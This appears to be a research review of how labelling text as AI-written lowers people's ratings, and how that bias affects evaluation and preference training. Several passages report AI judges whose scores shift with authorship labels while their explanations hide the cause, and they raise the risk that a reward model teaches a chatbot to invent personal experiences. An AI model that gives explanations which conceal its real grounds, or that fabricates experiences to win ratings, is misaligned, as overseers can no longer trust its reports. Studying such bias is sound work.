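A meta-analysis of consumer research pools 440 effects from 72 articles published between 2002 and 2023, with about 76,000 participants. Some of this research was done long before chatbots could write a good condolence letter. On average, people responded slightly less favorably to AI than to a human alternative (d = −0.21). The drop was larger for feelings (−0.31) than for behavior (−0.22) or for beliefs and judgments (−0.11).

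The figure for feelings is close to the rough average of 0.3 for empathic replies, but this may be a coincidence, because most studies in the meta-analysis concerned tasks such as managing operations, investing money or recommending products. About 80 percent of the effects came from tasks classed as objective.

The effect also varies widely between studies. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from −0.29 to −0.14, so we can be fairly sure that the average effect is negative. But the prediction interval, which covers the likely true effect in a new study of the same general kind, runs from −1.20 (a strong preference for the human) to 0.78 (a strong preference for the AI). True effects have a standard deviation of about 0.5, which implies that people would favor the AI in roughly a third of such studies. Bigger samples would not narrow this range much, because about 96 percent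 of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error.

Some of those differences concern whom the AI was compared with. People rated AI lower than a human expert (−0.27) but not lower than a non-expert (0.01). Emotional support may be an exception, since Yin's and Rubin's participants preferred the human label even though it referred to an ordinary stranger. The effect was also twice as large when the same people judged both AI and human versions (−0.38) as when different people judged each (−0.19).

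A recent experiment with fiction found little or no penalty for the AI label. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Claude write two stories of about 200 words and presented them as the work of "J. Taylor", of Claude, or with no author. The 254 people in the analysis gave average ratings of 4.72 out of 7 under the human label, 4.52 under the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of these differences was statistically significant. The human-AI gap was about 0.14 standard deviations, with a plausible range from roughly −0.17 to 0.45, so the result is compatible with no penalty or with one as large as Rubin's.

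Readers typically guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write when it was labeled as J. Taylor's and 6 minutes when it was labeled as Claude's. People who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, but this large difference in perceived effort produced at most a small difference in ratings. The impression of low effort may therefore not be enough on its own to cause a large penalty. It could matter more in a message of comfort than in a story written for anyone.

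### Whether the penalty is shrinking

In the broad meta-analysis, the average effect of an AI label shrank from −0.42 in studies published between 2015 and 2019 to −0.12 in those published since 2020. The effect on feelings shrank from −0.60 to −0.17, and the effect on beliefs and judgments went from −0.31 to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. People in the newer studies apparently judged AI's work about as favorably as a human's but still felt slightly worse about it.

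This does not show that any particular group of people changed their minds. The later studies may have used different tasks, better systems or more familiar products. The data also end in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, so they include little research on chatbots that can write fluent, personal replies.

Later experiments on empathic replies don't clearly show the decline continuing. The AI penalty was 0.49 in Yin's experiment, 0.34 in Rubin's first study, and 0.47 in Zhao's December 2025 replication of that study. These estimates are too few and too imprecise to show a trend, especially since Yin and colleagues measured feeling heard and the others measured empathy. To detect one, researchers would need to repeat the same experiment every year or two with the same replies and similar participants.

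### When people choose who replies

Many people can choose whether to turn to a person or a chatbot, and Wenger and colleagues gave participants this choice in their experiments. In the first three studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they chose between two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI", then read a reply that really came from the chosen source and rated it on a 7-point scale.

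| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Share choosing human | AI lead, empathy | AI lead, feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online | Five undergraduate research assistants | 57% | 0.89 (one combined score) | – |
| 2 | 196 students | Five undergraduate research assistants | 58% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 students | Highly rated online writers and crisis responders | 62% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
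| 4 | 148 online, own experiences | Online strangers, one per participant | 58% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

In every study, participants chose the human more often but rated the AI replies higher, and both results were statistically significant. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans was modest. In Study 2, the share of human choices varied between people only slightly more than if everyone had tossed the same coin, weighted 58 to 42 toward the human. Most participants were probably trying out both decks, which was easy over 20 turns. Someone who has to pick one source for a serious problem might have a much stronger preference.

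The AI lead was much smaller in Study 3 than in the first two studies. The most likely reason is that the human writers were better, although the situations also changed, and half of them were now happy. AI replies had no reliable lead over high-quality human replies in how connected participants felt to the writer or how authentic the reply seemed.

In Study 2, a one-point rise in perceived effort went with a one-point rise in empathy ratings for human replies, but only a 0.6-point rise for AI replies. Participants may hold a careless reply against a person more than against a program, but they might also have judged the effort from how much they liked the reply.

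In Study 4, participants chose whether they wanted a human or an AI to reply to each of six experiences from their own lives, some good and some bad. The researchers then picked one experience for which the person had wanted a human reply and one for which they had wanted an AI reply, and had both replies written. The AI replies scored about a quarter of a point higher than the human ones, whereas in Yin's experiment, honestly labeled human and AI replies scored about the same.

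### Whether people who choose AI explain its lead

People who like AI may choose it and then rate it generously, which could bias these ratings. Wenger and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each person's ratings of AI replies with their ratings of human ones. In Study 2, all 196 participants chose each deck at least once, so the result does not come from a minority of enthusiasts. Study 4 is more vulnerable to this bias because its comparison includes only 119 people and leaves out anyone who wanted a human for all six experiences.

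People may also choose different sources for different troubles. In Study 4, each participant rated two replies, each to a different experience. If people took their more painful experiences to a human, the human writers had the harder job, which might partly explain their lower ratings.

Nobody in these studies got an AI reply after asking for a human one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation in two experiments. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a human or an AI. The researchers then assigned partners at random regardless of their choice, so only some participants got the kind of partner they had asked for. Participants knew whether their partner was a human or an AI before the five-minute conversation began. The human partners were other participants, and the AI was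 GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Both had instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

Among the 944 people in the analysis, only those who had chosen AI rated its support as better than a human's, so whatever AI did better didn't outweigh any AI penalty for people who had wanted a person. We can therefore learn from Wenger's ratings how people judge AI replies they asked for, but little about how they would judge an AI reply given to them in place of a human one.

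The reason the choice mattered is less clear. People may simply like getting what they asked for. But those who chose AI presumably already thought better of it, and would perhaps have rated it higher even without a choice. The experiments do not separate these explanations, because Shi and colleagues could randomize which partner people got but not which one they preferred.

### Expectation against experience

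People choose a source based on what they expect from it, but they rate a reply after reading it. This difference may explain much of the choice paradox. Before any conversation, Shi and colleagues asked 1,894 people what it would be like to share an experience with a human and with an AI. Participants expected more emotional support from a human (d = 0.43) but also more judgment (d = 0.71), and about equally good advice from both. The more support people expected from a human relative to AI, the more likely they were to choose a human.

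Across six studies with 3,341 participants, Raveendhran and Foulk found that low expectations of AI can help it by making its empathy a pleasant surprise and reducing fear of judgment. In their fourth study, participants expected less empathy from AI than from humans before having real conversations, but afterward they saw AI as exceeding their expectations by more than human supporters did. Two further studies linked this surprise to higher ratings of how effective the support was.

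But the advantage from surprise should fade as people learn what chatbots can do, and Raveendhran and Foulk acknowledge that changing expectations could alter their results. They also studied only minor upsets, such as rude remarks, and measured the effects immediately after the support.

Expectations seem to change with use. In Shi's experiments, one conversation with an AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had wanted a human. In a 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences shifted toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This shift could narrow the gap between what people choose and what they rate highly. The AI penalty may not shrink, though, because someone can grow used to a chatbot's help and still value the same words more from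 a person.

*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many users combine these attitudes. In the summer of 2025, the researchers interviewed 21 Americans, all of whom had felt empathy from a chatbot. Although most thought that AI neither cared nor shared their feelings, they valued how thoroughly it understood their situation and how much it helped, and they told it more sensitive things than they otherwise would have. The interviews show that someone can feel well understood by a chatbot without believing that it cares, but not how common this is, because the researchers recruited only people who had felt empathy from AI.

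## Blind and labelled comparisons in evaluating AI text

To find out whether AI text is better than human text, researchers and companies often show raters one of each and ask which they prefer. Raters don't know who wrote each text in a blind comparison, while in a labeled one they are told, sometimes falsely. Since AI wording tends to raise ratings and an AI label tends to lower them, raters can prefer the AI text in a blind comparison but the human text when the same pair is correctly labeled.

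### The same passages under three sets of labels

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested how author labels affect judgments of literary style. They used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book by the French writer Raymond Queneau that retells a dull story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 ways. They took 30 of his versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest one in the same 30 styles, such as Cockney or science fiction. Then 556 people each read five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the named style. One group saw no author labels, a second saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped.

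The table shows how often raters chose the AI text. It also includes results from 13 AI models that took the same test and from an earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

| Raters and task | No label | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin, people, literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Haverals and Martin, AI models, literary style | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
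| Zhu and colleagues, people, rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues, people, news summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, people, persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

People who saw no labels chose GPT-4's passage over Queneau's 55.3 percent of the time. Among people who saw true labels, that share fell to 47.8 percent, which puts Queneau slightly ahead. His lead could easily be due to chance, since each group made only about 930 choices, and it would take about 4,000 to reliably tell 47.8 percent from an even split. The true labels clearly removed GPT-4's lead, but they may have produced only a tie.

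Averaging the two labeled groups cancels out the label's effect, because the AI passage was labeled as AI in one group and as human in the other. The average is 54.7 percent, close to the blind result. The wording therefore put GPT-4's share about 5 points above an even split, while the label moved it about 7 points in either direction. The label could change the outcome because the passages were so evenly matched.

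The total shift of 13.7 percentage points is about the same size as the AI penalty in earlier experiments, although it looks larger. A small penalty can decide the choice when a rater likes two texts almost equally. If the texts were equally good, a penalty of 0.3 standard deviations would lead raters to choose the AI text about 42 percent of the time with true labels and 58 percent with swapped ones.

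Some of the shift may reflect respect for a famous author, since the human label named Queneau and his translator. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found a similar bias, but they tested only AI models in that version.

### An earlier swap with everyday texts

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) had already swapped labels on more ordinary writing. Three AI models rephrased introductions to Wikipedia articles, summarized news stories and wrote persuasive paragraphs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared each AI text with a human one. They made 16,200 judgments about which text was more readable, more relevant and clear, or more persuasive.

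In all three tasks, raters slightly preferred the AI texts when nothing was labelled and clearly preferred the human texts when the labels were correct. They chose the AI rephrasings 51.2 percent of the time without labels and 68.4 percent of the time when the label said a human had written them. The labels named no famous author, so prestige can't explain the effect in general.

The shift from true to swapped labels was 32 to 37 points, more than twice the shift among the readers of Queneau. Two versions of the same encyclopedia paragraph may differ so little that raters rely on the label. The workers also earned 42 to 60 cents for each short task, which may have encouraged shortcuts. Seeing both labels side by side may have enlarged the effect too, as it probably did in Ovsyannikova's experiments.

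The unlabeled condition in Zhu and colleagues' experiment was not completely neutral, because raters had to guess which text a human had written before they chose the better one. Their guesses were right only about half the time for rephrasing and persuasion, but the question made them think about AI, and they could still mark down whichever text they suspected. Haverals and Martin's unlabeled group saw no mention of AI.

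### What blind clinicians measured

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on Reddit's AskDocs forum. Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without knowing the sources. They preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6 percent of 585 judgments, and rated 45 percent of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5 percent of the doctors'.

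ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52, but length doesn't fully explain the raters' preference. They still preferred ChatGPT's answers 62 percent of the time when the doctors' answers were among the longest quarter.

The blind comparison by Ayers and colleagues tested the wording of the answers. The raters were clinicians and coauthors of the study, and none had asked the questions. They could say whether an answer to someone who had swallowed a toothpick sounded kind, but not how that person would feel on learning that a chatbot had written it. Ayers and colleagues acknowledged that patients might judge empathy differently and might react badly to AI-written answers. They mainly wanted to know whether chatbots could draft messages for clinicians to edit, and a blind comparison is a reasonable first step in finding out.

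Most later medical research used the same approach. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* pools 13 studies and reports an AI advantage of 0.87 standard deviations for empathy. Nearly all the ratings were blind, and they came from clinicians, students or people standing in for the patient. An advantage that large should outweigh an AI penalty of 0.3, but only if the people receiving the replies respond to the wording as strongly as these raters did.

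The available tests with labels suggest that AI would often keep its lead over doctors in medical messages. It did in an experiment by Ruben and colleagues, which reused 65 of these AskDocs exchanges. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, found the same with smaller differences. They showed 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system invented exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. Satisfaction was 0.30 points higher on a 5-point scale for AI-written replies than for those by doctors, and 0.13 points lower when a note named AI rather than the clinician as the writer. With accurate labels, AI would therefore lead by about 0.17 points, though a label could reverse a smaller lead.

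### AI models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often have an AI model score texts instead, a method known as "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). In Haverals and Martin's test, labels affected the models' choices too. The 13 models chose GPT-4's passage 29.8 percent of the time with true labels and 64.1 percent with swapped ones. This shift of 34.3 points is 2.5 times the human one, and every model shifted more than the average for people. In a second experiment, 14 models judged their own and one another's passages, and the shift was 25.8 points.

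The human raters in Zhu's experiment shifted by about as much as the models did here, so this result doesn't show that AI judges are more biased than people in general.

The models' explanations changed along with their choices. With true labels, models praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the human translator's Cockney passage. When the same passage was labelled as AI, Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible", and another model called it "caricatured". Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations, each pair given by one model for the same two texts, first under true labels and then under swapped ones. The model's choice differed in about a third of the pairs.

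*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that AI judges favored texts labeled as the work of an expert, then those labeled human, then AI, then unknown origin, but almost never mentioned the label in their explanations. Someone who read only one explanation would see a plausible argument about spelling or genre and no sign of bias. Swapping the labels and seeing whether the scores change is therefore a better test than checking the explanations, which would miss most of the problem.

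The size of the bias depends on the task. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o chose the first of two stories 78 percent of the time when that story was labeled as human-written and the second as AI-written, and 62 percent when the labels were reversed. In a separate test with responses, the figures were 45 and 41 percent. Judges may rely on the label more when quality is a matter of taste. But in *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), all eight AI judges also put more trust in health answers labeled as human, so the bias is not limited to fiction.

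Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found in *Label Over Logic?* that people were more biased by authorship labels than AI models were when judging arguments. They showed 505 people news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. On a 5-point scale of logical accuracy, people rated the faulty comments 3.35 when they were labelled as human-written and 2.53 when they were labelled as AI-written. The label made little difference to ratings of sound comments, so the human label mainly made people more forgiving of bad reasoning. The label barely changed the ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

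A clear standard helps only if the judge applies it. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt at it used the letter nine times. The AI judges chose this failed attempt 29 percent of the time when it was labeled as AI and 64 percent when labeled as human, and one judge praised it for leaving out the "e".

The bias persists in newer models but seems smaller, at least when the label is only a file name. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in 90 AI-written texts from 0 to 10. Naming an AI system instead of a person in the file name lowered the average score by 0.11 to 0.13 points, depending on the judge. The effect was less predictable in an earlier test with four texts that Popov wrote. Sonnet gave higher scores on average when the file name credited an AI, and for one text its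 average differed by 0.85 points between the most and least favorable file names.

Popov suggests removing identifying information before scoring, and averaging the scores of several models. Removing the information is more reliable. Averaging can even out quirks that differ between models, but all three judges gave the AI-written texts lower scores when the file name indicated AI, and averaging would not remove that shared penalty.

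An automated judge meant to assess wording should therefore not be given any information about who wrote the text, even in a file name. Telling the judge the source doesn't make it a substitute for an informed reader, because the label may affect its ratings much more than a person's, as with Queneau, or much less, as with the fallacies. Anyone who wants to predict how informed people will respond needs ratings from informed people, at least to check the model against.

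### Designing a comparison

The right design depends on whether evaluators want to measure the wording or how supported people feel. A hospital choosing software to draft messages for nurses to rewrite mainly needs to know which drafts are best, and a blind comparison can show that. If the hospital plans to have a chatbot answer patients directly and to tell them so, it needs to know how patients feel about replies they know are AI-written. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* found that disclosure lowered readers' opinions most for social and interpersonal writing, so evaluators could infer little about a letter to a friend in the hospital from a small penalty for an encyclopedia entry.

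Evaluators who want to know whether people feel supported should vary the label and the true source of the replies separately. Otherwise, if the AI replies do badly, the developer can't tell whether the writing needs improving or people would object to any reply labelled as AI.

A group that sees no label is also useful, because readers don't always make the same assumption about unlabeled text. Cavalier and colleagues found no clear difference in satisfaction between unlabeled messages and messages labeled as a clinician's. In the fallacy experiment, however, readers rated unlabeled faulty comments (2.40) much like those labeled as AI (2.53). A blind score is therefore not a reliable substitute for the score under a human label.

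A study of whether people feel understood should use raters who have received a reply about their own situation. Outside raters can disagree even when none of them knows who wrote the replies. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* describes a study in which rheumatologists and patients with lupus rated answers by ChatGPT and by specialists on a 10-point scale. For answers in Chinese, the rheumatologists rated ChatGPT's about half a point higher, while the patients showed no clear preference. For answers in English, the patients rated ChatGPT's 1.3 points higher, while the rheumatologists showed no clear preference. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, laypeople were most satisfied with AI answers about cardiology, while clinicians rated those about endocrinology highest for information and empathy.

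Recipients are harder to recruit than outside raters, so a sensible compromise is to have outside raters weed out poor replies and save the recipients for the final comparison. Each recipient should see a single reply if that is how the system will work. A forced choice between two replies can make a slight preference look like a strong one.

Researchers also need to check whether participants noticed and believed the label, but only after the rating task, so that the questions don't influence the ratings. Ideally, they report the results both with and without the people who fail these checks. Nahar and colleagues did this, and their main finding held either way.

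Evaluators should report the blind and labeled results together and decide before collecting data which one will settle the question. For example, a developer learns more from "Readers chose the AI passage 55 percent of the time without labels and 48 percent of the time with true ones" than from either number alone. If people will be free to choose between a human and an AI, evaluators should also record that choice, because people may rate one higher but choose the other, as they did in the study by Wenger and colleagues.

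## Whether the AI label biases training on human ratings

Developers also train chatbots on people's side-by-side comparisons of replies. If people value kind words less when they know AI wrote them, a chatbot trained on their choices might learn to offer fewer. The label would not have this effect if it lowered the ratings of all replies equally, because the training uses only the difference between two replies.

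### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

The usual way to train on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. AI models write two or more replies to the same message, and a person picks the best one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of such choices. Asked about the South African president, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

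*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained on every pair within each ranking, so a ranking of nine replies yielded 36 pairs.

Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each reply a score r, called the reward. The predicted chance that a rater prefers reply y1 to reply y2 is

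P(y1 preferred) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, 1 gives 73 percent and 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the rewards until the replies people chose tend to score higher than those they rejected.

Finally, developers tune the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, give the usual goal as maximizing the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. The subtracted term keeps the chatbot's replies close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

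### What raters know about the source

Raters who compare two replies usually know that AI wrote both. OpenAI told contractors that they were evaluating "model outputs", and the instructions for a test of toxic text mentioned "our AI models". *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) told its raters to expect "two AI-generated answers". People who rate a chatbot while using it, as PRISM's participants did, also know this. The instructions quoted here come from evaluations of trained models, but people whose choices are used to train models do much the same job.

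For borderline cases, OpenAI told contractors in its guidelines to ask which output they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". This wording may have led some to picture a person. The paper's example prompts include a user telling an AI "I'm feeling kind of down today", so contractors probably had to judge some comforting replies.

### A penalty that cancels out

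Suppose the AI label lowers the value of every reply by the same amount, b. The rater then compares r1 − b with r2 − b, and the difference is

(r1 − b) − (r2 − b) = r1 − r2.

If the AI label lowers every reply's rating by the same penalty b, the penalty cancels out, however large it is. Raters make the same choices and rankings as they would under a human label, so developers get the same reward model and chatbot. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which tunes the chatbot on the choices without a reward model. Its formula also depends only on a difference between the two replies, so b cancels there too.

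The penalty may vary by message. Ratings could drop more for replies about grief than for replies about spreadsheets, but both replies in a pair answer the same message, so their ratings drop by the same amount.

An AI label could also make raters less attentive, so that differences between replies affect their ratings less. If a difference of 0.3 shrank to 0.15, the share preferring the better reply would fall from 57 to 54 percent. The reward model would still be trained to favor the better reply, but on a weaker signal.

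### A penalty that falls on some content

The label's effect doesn't cancel out if it lowers ratings more for some kinds of content than for others. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest such a difference, since an AI label lowered ratings more for replies emphasizing sharing or care than for replies emphasizing understanding.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a woman writes that her father is in the hospital and her brother hasn't called. Reply A recognizes her worry and says warmly that it feels for her. Reply B recognizes both her worry and her anger at her brother but expresses no feelings of its own. A scores 1 for understanding and 1 for expressed sharing and care, while B scores 1.5 for understanding and 0 for sharing and care. Raters give understanding a weight of 1 under either label. They give sharing and care a weight of 0.8 if they think a person wrote the replies,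 but only 0.3 if they think AI did.

| | Both labeled human | Both labeled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of reply A | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 |
| Value of reply B | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Difference, A − B | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Share preferring A | 57% | 45% |

The majority now prefers B, although neither reply has changed. B shows 0.5 more understanding, so A leads only when raters give care a weight above 0.5. If the AI label reduced the weight to 0.6 instead of 0.3, A would keep a slight lead.

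Tuning can greatly magnify such a difference. In theory, optimal tuning multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot can write only A or B, starts out writing each half the time, and is tuned with β set to 0.1. It would end up writing A 95 percent of the time with the human-label rewards, and 12 percent of the time with the AI-label rewards. Training rarely reaches this optimum, but a modest shift in ratings can still cause a large shift in the chatbot's behavior.

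The effect on a general-purpose chatbot would probably be small, because few comparisons depend on emotion. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) gives the trait "expresses more emotion" a relevance of 0.10 to 0.15 in three collections of preference data, compared with 0.20 to 0.71 for structured formatting. If about 12 percent of pairs involved a trade-off like the one between A and B, and the label shifted choices in those pairs by 12 points, about 1.5 percent of all choices would change. But nearly all of the changed choices would come from emotional conversations, so the effect could be much larger for a chatbot built for emotional support. Many raters also judge replies to other people's messages, and such readers seem to mind an AI label less than recipients do.

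### What existing preference data suggest

If raters discount expressions of care from AI, the replies they choose should sound less like a person talking than the ones they reject. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) tested this in five collections of preference data. It used GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how likely each reply was to follow "he said" or "she said" rather than "it said". "Hello!" scores as human-like on this measure, while computer code does not.

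The preferred replies sounded less human than the rejected ones in all five collections. The difference was small, and the largest was about 4 percent, in PRISM. For greetings in PRISM, however, the preferred replies sounded slightly more human. The researchers also tuned a Llama 3 model on 500 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, chosen without regard to tone, and its replies also became less human-sounding. Training can therefore pass raters' mild preference on to a chatbot even when nobody intends it.

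In a separate test, people compared replies from the original Llama model and a version tuned to sound less human. They chose the tuned version 40 percent of the time and the original 36 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of their comments fit the idea that people discount care from AI. One person wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry", explaining that AI does not feel things. Another objected to AI pretending to care.

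But the AI label can't explain the whole pattern. One of the five collections consists of Reddit comments written by people, and even there the preferred comments sounded less human. Raters also praised the less human replies for being shorter and more informative, so they may prefer a reply that skips "Happy to help!" because it gets to the point sooner. None of the five collections includes the same replies under a human label, so Cheng and colleagues could not separate the label's effect from the effects of length and informativeness.

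Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for the traits that predict which reply wins, after adjusting for length. Their results on emotional support are mixed:

| Collection | Who wrote the replies | Trait | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | AI | Generic emotional support instead of actionable advice | +7% |
| Community Alignment | AI | Focus on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5% |
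| Reddit | People | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10% |

Raters in PRISM knew they were talking to AI and still favored emotional support over advice, so the label doesn't generally make such support a disadvantage, though it might reduce the advantage. The larger figure for Reddit is consistent with that, but Reddit users also differ from PRISM's paid participants and discuss different topics. The traits compared are not quite the same either, since an anecdote can be useful without being kind.

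### Where a uniform penalty would matter

A penalty that lowers all AI replies equally still matters when raters compare an AI reply with a human one, because it lowers only the AI reply's rating. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), people preferred a model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 79 percent of the time. If an AI label had imposed a penalty of 0.3 standard deviations, that share would have fallen to about 73 percent. The same penalty would have pushed a 55 percent share below 50 percent.

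Blind comparisons avoid most of this bias. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) had 100 university students compare real answers from an online discussion platform with AI-written ones, without labels. But the same page asked them which answer they would endorse and which looked more like a real user's. As in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the second question could lead raters to penalize whichever answer they suspect is AI-written.

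If raters compare labeled human and AI replies but the reward model receives only the text, it will associate the label's penalty with whatever distinguishes AI text from human text. For example, some of the human replies in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study mentioned the writer's own experience, but none of the AI replies did. A reward model trained on such comparisons might therefore score replies with personal stories higher, and a chatbot tuned on it might start inventing personal experiences.

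Training on rankings can reinforce a word that merely tends to appear in better replies, because rankings don't record why one reply was chosen over another. Hahm and colleagues trained a model so that its better replies tended to contain the word "AI", then had GPT-4.1 rank the replies by quality. After the model was trained on those rankings, the share of its replies containing the word rose from 19 percent to 100 percent, even though GPT-4.1 preferred the reply without "AI" 79 percent of the time when two replies were otherwise similar.

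Some developers train on single scores instead of comparisons. In one version that Lee and colleagues tested, an AI model scores each reply from 1 to 10, and the score is used directly as the reward. Subtracting the same amount b from every score still doesn't change the ideal chatbot, because the rescaling removes it.

The penalty would matter, however, if a developer kept only replies above a fixed score. In Zhao's replication, a cutoff of 9 out of 10 would fall between the average empathy ratings for the two labels, so it would probably reject more replies labeled as AI. The penalty would also matter if the developer pooled scores collected under different labels, or if many replies were already at the bottom of the scale, where the label could not lower their scores further.

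The same issue arises when AI judges replace human raters. If a judge is told that both replies came from AI, a uniform penalty for AI replies cancels out, as it does with people. If it is told the source of only one reply, or a different source for each, its bias about sources enters the training data. Lee and colleagues had their judge compare each pair twice, in both orders, because AI judges can favor a reply for its position. Reversing the order would not remove a bias about sources, because the label moves with the reply.

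### How unreliable choices reach the reward model

Even without a label effect, people's choices between replies are unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of replies in a task described to them as "AI response evaluation". After some choices, a new page showed the reply they had selected and asked why they chose it. In four of each person's 20 comparisons, the page secretly showed the rejected reply instead. Participants did not object to 91 percent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

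Many participants defended the reply they had rejected. One chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When then shown a different answer that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Some of the 91 percent of choices may still have reflected real preferences. Participants could not see the two replies together after choosing, so some may have forgotten which was which. Others may have noticed a swap but said nothing, since two in five showed some awareness of the swaps, in some cases only when asked afterward. Still, the result suggests that many people have only weak preferences between such replies, so a label could influence them.

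Wu then tested how bad choices affect a reward model by randomly reversing some of the recorded choices in a large public collection. In a small model, the average gap in reward between preferred and rejected replies halved when Wu reversed about 16 percent of the choices. In a larger model, it halved at about 33 percent. The small model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent were reversed.

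Random reversals in ratings are easier to overcome than a tendency to give AI replies less credit for care. In the example above, 57 percent of raters preferred reply A under the human label. If 30 percent of their choices were reversed at random, raters would still choose A 53 percent of the time, and enough ratings would reveal its lead. The AI label reduced A's share to 45 percent, so collecting more ratings would only make developers more confident that B was better.

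The pairs that a label is most likely to flip may also matter most for training. In two further tests, Wu reversed 30 percent of the choices. Reversing the clearest choices left most of the reward signal intact, but reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it. A label that lowers ratings of care would mostly flip close pairs, such as replies A and B. The comparison is imperfect because Wu reversed all of the closest choices, while a label would change only some of them.

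A label effect would be even harder to detect than Wu's reversals. Wu checked the damaged models against the original choices, but a developer normally checks a reward model against other choices by the same raters, who saw the same AI label. The model could therefore predict those choices very well and still reproduce the raters' tendency to give less credit for care.

### Whether the discount is a bias

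One argument is that ratings under an AI label are the right training data, because people who use a chatbot normally know that it is AI, just as the raters do. If users also find "My heart aches for you" hollow from a machine, a chatbot that learns to avoid the phrase gives them what they want. Raters who thought a person had written the replies would bias the training toward words that users might dislike.

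Users' stated preferences give this view some support. *PRISM-X* (2026) sorted such preferences into groups, including one about whether an AI should seem human, and especially about "not pretending to be a person". In the study by Nahar and colleagues, participants ranked the kinds of news comments they wanted to read. They put comments written by people, with or without AI help, first and comments with no stated source last. Their rankings did not differ significantly with the labels they had seen during the experiment, which suggests a settled preference. But wanting people to write news comments is different from wanting an AI to sound less caring.

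The argument also depends on the reader knowing that AI wrote the reply. Many people ask chatbots to draft messages they will send under their own name. A friend who receives a condolence note will read it as the sender's words, and the sender's sorrow may be real. If raters have scored expressions of sorrow low, the chatbot may write a colder note than the sender or the friend would like. The relevant label is the one the final reader sees, so a developer might need different ratings for drafting a letter and for comforting a user directly.

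Raters may also be poor stand-ins for users. A contractor who spends a minute judging a reply to a stranger can easily dismiss kind words that would help someone in distress. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it largely let crowdworkers use "their own intuitions" about what was helpful. Some may have thought that being helpful means giving information for an AI but giving comfort for a person. The AI label would then lead them to rate replies on information rather than comfort, even if it didn't change how much they valued comfort.

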